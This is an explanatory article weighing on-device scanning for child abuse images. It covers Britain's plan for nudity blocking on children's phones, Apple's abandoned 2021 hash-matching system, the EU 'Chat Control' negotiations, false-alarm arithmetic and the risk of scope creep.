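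In 2024, 91% of the reports that the IWF confirmed contained at least one "self-generated" image or video. Nandy misstated this figure when telling Parliament that children themselves generate 91% of these images. According to the IWF's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026), self-generated material appeared in 85% of confirmed reports in 2025 but made up only 25% of the individual images and 45% of the videos. Together, that is a little over a quarter of the material, or about 140,000 images and videos. The problem is very large by either measure, but blocking children's cameras would not stop most of the material, even if every country did it.

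Blackmail is another argument for requiring these monitors. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) helps run a service where children can ask to have pictures of themselves removed. The service received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, though some of the rise may be because more children know about it.

Apple and Google told ministers that the technology and privacy questions complicate the plan, The Next Web reports. One concern was pictures that people would not want blocked, such as holiday photos or a picture for a doctor. Blocking such a picture does more harm than blurring it, because a teenager can open a blurred picture of a rash and still send it to a doctor, but can't send a blocked one.

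The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected to what it called digital ID checks and surveillance software. For adults, the ID check may be the greater intrusion. A picture check that stays on the phone sends no information to anyone, but adults must prove their age to someone or have their phone block their own legal pictures.

Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher at King's College London, called scanning on the device "the least evil approach" but warned that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages. Whether that infrastructure is dangerous depends largely on what the phone does with the result of a scan.

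### A nuisance or an accusation

The British government has asked for a monitor that blocks a picture without reporting it to anyone. Other proposals would have the monitor report what it finds to a company, a charity or the police. Tsai's blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025) quotes a reader who makes the same distinction, saying that Apple's nudity warnings are meant to keep children from seeing or sending nudity, while the European proposal is meant to catch adults who share abuse images.

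The difference matters most when the monitor is wrong. Suppose people send 1 billion images a day from monitored phones, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That is about 1 million false alarms a day. A false alarm is a nuisance if the verdict stays on the phone, but if the phone reports it, the sender is accused of a serious crime, and a stranger may have to look at a private picture to clear them.

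Most of the accusations would be false, because illegal images are rare. If one image in a million is illegal, the billion includes 1,000 of them, and a monitor that catches 90% raises 900 correct alarms. With b for the share of images that are illegal, c for the share of those that the monitor catches and f for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

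The table uses these invented numbers and varies only the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000,000 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 900 | 99.9% |

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be far better than the phone version of Shieldstral achieved in testing, but a reporting system would have to be thousands of times more accurate than that. Critics and defenders disagree about whether any such system is that accurate.

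By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter against the European plans. According to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), they argue that an error rate of just a few per cent would expose the data of millions of innocent people. Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection* reproduces an earlier letter, from September 2025, which says that no filter can be accurate enough for hundreds of millions of users.

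The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* answers an earlier version of this argument. It says people made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for recognising known abuse images, but "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". The Centre also asks how the researchers could predict millions of errors a day while complaining that nobody had openly evaluated the technology.

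Neither side can settle this question without published error rates. PhotoDNA compares a picture with a list of images that people have already confirmed as illegal, so its record is good evidence about that task but weak evidence about judging a picture nobody has seen before, or deciding whether an adult is grooming a child.

### Apple's plan of 2021

Apple announced both kinds of monitor in August 2021, one for nudity and one for illegal images. The nudity monitor blurred nude pictures in children's messages and warned the child. Apple planned to notify parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent such a picture, but dropped the notification before release after critics said it could endanger some children. The nudity monitor still exists under the name Communication Safety.

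The other would have searched for known abuse images among the pictures that people uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. It relied on perceptual hashes. Unlike the hashes used in attestation, these are designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The system would have worked as follows:

1. Apple puts a disguised list of hashes of known abuse images on every phone.
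2. Before uploading a picture, the phone calculates its hash and compares it with the list in encrypted form, so that neither the phone nor its user learns the result.
3. The phone attaches the encrypted result to the upload.
4. Apple can unlock the results only when an account has about 30 matches.
5. Apple's staff then look at the matching pictures. If they are abuse images, Apple closes the account and reports it to the American clearing house for such material.

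Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. This estimate is so low largely because flagging an account requires 30 matches. Someone with 10,000 photos and a false match rate of 0.1% would expect 10 false matches, but if the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be only about 1 in 4 million. Errors may not be independent, though, since a parent who takes forty nearly identical photos of a baby could get forty false matches from one mistake.

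Within weeks, researchers had made pairs of unrelated pictures that shared a hash. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

*Bugs in our Pockets*, by the computer scientist Hal Abelson and colleagues, appeared two months after Apple's announcement. It treats client-side scanning as a general method, with Apple's system as one careful example. It argues that a scanner on every phone searches everyone, whereas a wiretap targets a suspect. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises this argument as bulk interception spread across people's devices. *Bugs in our Pockets* adds that such a scanner can reach pictures its owner has never sent. Apple's would have checked only uploads, but Apple could change that limit. Offenders can also study the scanner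 on their own phones.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then the technical directors of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency GCHQ, defended client-side scanning in a personal capacity in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They argued that the debate lumps together very different crimes, such as two offenders exchanging known images and an adult grooming a child, which call for different technical responses, each with its own risks. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations, though they wanted more research. They suggested, for example, that child-protection charities in several countries could jointly decide what goes on a list of known images, to keep a government from adding its own targets. For grooming, a language model on the phone could look for warning signs.

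Their approach is better than arguing about scanning in the abstract, and it allows designs that only warn a child. But charities can control only the list, and they can't stop a government from ordering the phone's maker to use a different one.

### The European proposal

The European Commission's 2022 draft regulation would have extended scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages by checking them on the user's device. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of talks. The negotiating position the member states adopted in November 2025 no longer included an explicit duty to scan all private messages. Tsai quotes critics who say it instead puts indirect pressure on companies to scan.

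A temporary law already lets companies scan unencrypted messages, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. Parliament rejected an extension in March 2026 but reversed itself in July, so the law now runs until 3 April 2028. It expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Scanning is voluntary for the company, but users can avoid it only by choosing another service.

The European institutions are now negotiating permanent rules. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026, at least nine countries want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, and only of specific suspects with a judge's approval. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats. A campaigner cited in *Encryption and the scope of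 voluntary scanning* points out that the Commission's own review of voluntary scanning does not clearly answer whether mass scanning is proportionate.

In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent rules too, which would exclude scanning on the device. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a document, leaked on 1 December, in which the Irish presidency of the Council proposes to drop the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies check messages on people's phones before encrypting them. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators hope to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law continues.

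### Whether one purpose leads to others

In the House of Lords on 9 June 2026, Lord Young of Acton, director of the Free Speech Union, objected that tools for mass surveillance and censorship "never remain narrowly scoped", as Parallel Parliament (2026) records. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Once a monitor is on every phone, changing what it looks for costs little.
2. Someone with power over the monitor will want it to look for more.
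3. Users will be unable to detect the change, or unable to stop it.
4. Therefore, a monitor built for one purpose will be turned to others.

The claim that these monitors take little effort to repurpose is sound. Google can already replace SafetyCore through an ordinary update. A list of hashes is even easier to extend, because the hash of a political cartoon looks just like the hash of an abuse image. Turning the British blocker into a surveillance tool would take more work, because the government would have to make it send reports and keep it running on the phones of adults who had passed the age check. Engineers could make both changes fairly easily, but people would almost certainly notice.

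People are also already asking for more. The IWF's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), written with other charities, asks the British government for nudity blocking on children's devices. It also asks the government to consider mandatory detection and blocking of abuse images on everyone's devices, starting with known images, and calls for encrypted services to check pictures before encrypting them. In Europe, many governments want to make a temporary permission permanent. These extensions all still concern child abuse, so they are evidence that a monitor's scope tends to grow towards related aims, but much weaker evidence about whether governments would use it against journalists or protesters. Lawmakers also removed encrypted messages from the European proposal, at least provisionally, so it is too strong to say that the scope never narrows.

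One reply is that a narrow law can restrict the monitor to its original purpose. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Lord Young that the plan concerned only nudity detection on children's phones and that verified adults could switch it off. Her answer described the present plan but did not limit future ones. A law that banned the monitor from reporting anything would be a firmer limit, because a later government would have to repeal the ban in public. That law would still apply only in Britain, and another country could demand that Apple use the same software differently. Apple said in 2021 that it would refuse such demands, but refusing is much harder once a country's law requires compliance.

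Public lists of hashes would make secret additions harder. Apple planned to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, and to publish a fingerprint of the whole list so users could check that they all had the same one. Nobody can publish the images, so the public would have to trust the organisations about which images the hashes represent. A nudity classifier has no list to publish, because what it detects is encoded in its weights.

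Verifiable software, such as an app recorded in a transparency log, helps protect against secret changes to the monitor. But if a government openly changed the monitor for everyone, the only protection would be political.

The argument is therefore more worrying when more of a surveillance system already exists. Apple's 2021 plan included a secret list and a way to report people, so extending it would have required only adding entries to the list. The British plan has neither, though it would put a monitor on a great many phones.

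### What tampering would mean

Each design also fails differently when someone gets around it.

| Design | If a child gets around it | If an offender gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity blocking on children's devices, without reports | The child loses the protection | The offender has to work through the child, because an adult's own phone need not block anything |
| Blocking of abuse images on all devices, without reports | A picture the child was pressured into taking can spread | The offender can share images, but other people's phones still block them |
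| Scanning of all devices, with reports | The child may avoid being reported over their own picture | The offender escapes the report, while everyone else's pictures are still checked |

Under the British plan, a child could defeat the blocker by passing as an adult. Many children in the BMG survey had already got around simpler age checks on websites. Lord Markham asked about children who stay on old operating systems. The minister replied that the plan covers old devices, and that a parent who hands down a phone should only have to reset it. But blocking the camera would probably require a change to the operating system, and many older phones no longer get updates. The chairman of SafeToNet, a British company that sells nudity-blocking software, calls its product "tamperproof". The government repeats this claim in its announcement without citing any test.

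Even a blocker that some children can defeat would probably prevent some abuse. A curious 15-year-old may spend an evening getting around it and suffer little harm. But when a blackmailer is pressing a child for a picture, each obstacle gives the child more time to tell someone and a truthful reason for not sending one. A patient offender could coach the child past the obstacle, so the blocker can't replace other help.

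A reporting system is meant to catch offenders, so it depends much more on them not getting around it. Suppose the people who send two-thirds of the illegal images in the earlier example find a way around the scanner. The correct alarms would fall from 900 a day to 300, but the million false ones would remain.

Such a system can end up reporting children. A teenager who sends a nude picture of themselves to a partner may be breaking the law on abuse images, and a scanner that recognises new images can't distinguish that from exploitation. Lynn Perry, chief executive of the children's charity Barnardo's, supports the British plan but says it must protect children without criminalising them. That is much easier if the software blocks images without reporting them.

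Someone can also attack a scanner without disabling it. In their letter of December 2026, the researchers warn that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people. If the monitor only blocks images, the victim can't send the picture, but if it reports them, the victim may have to explain the match to the police.
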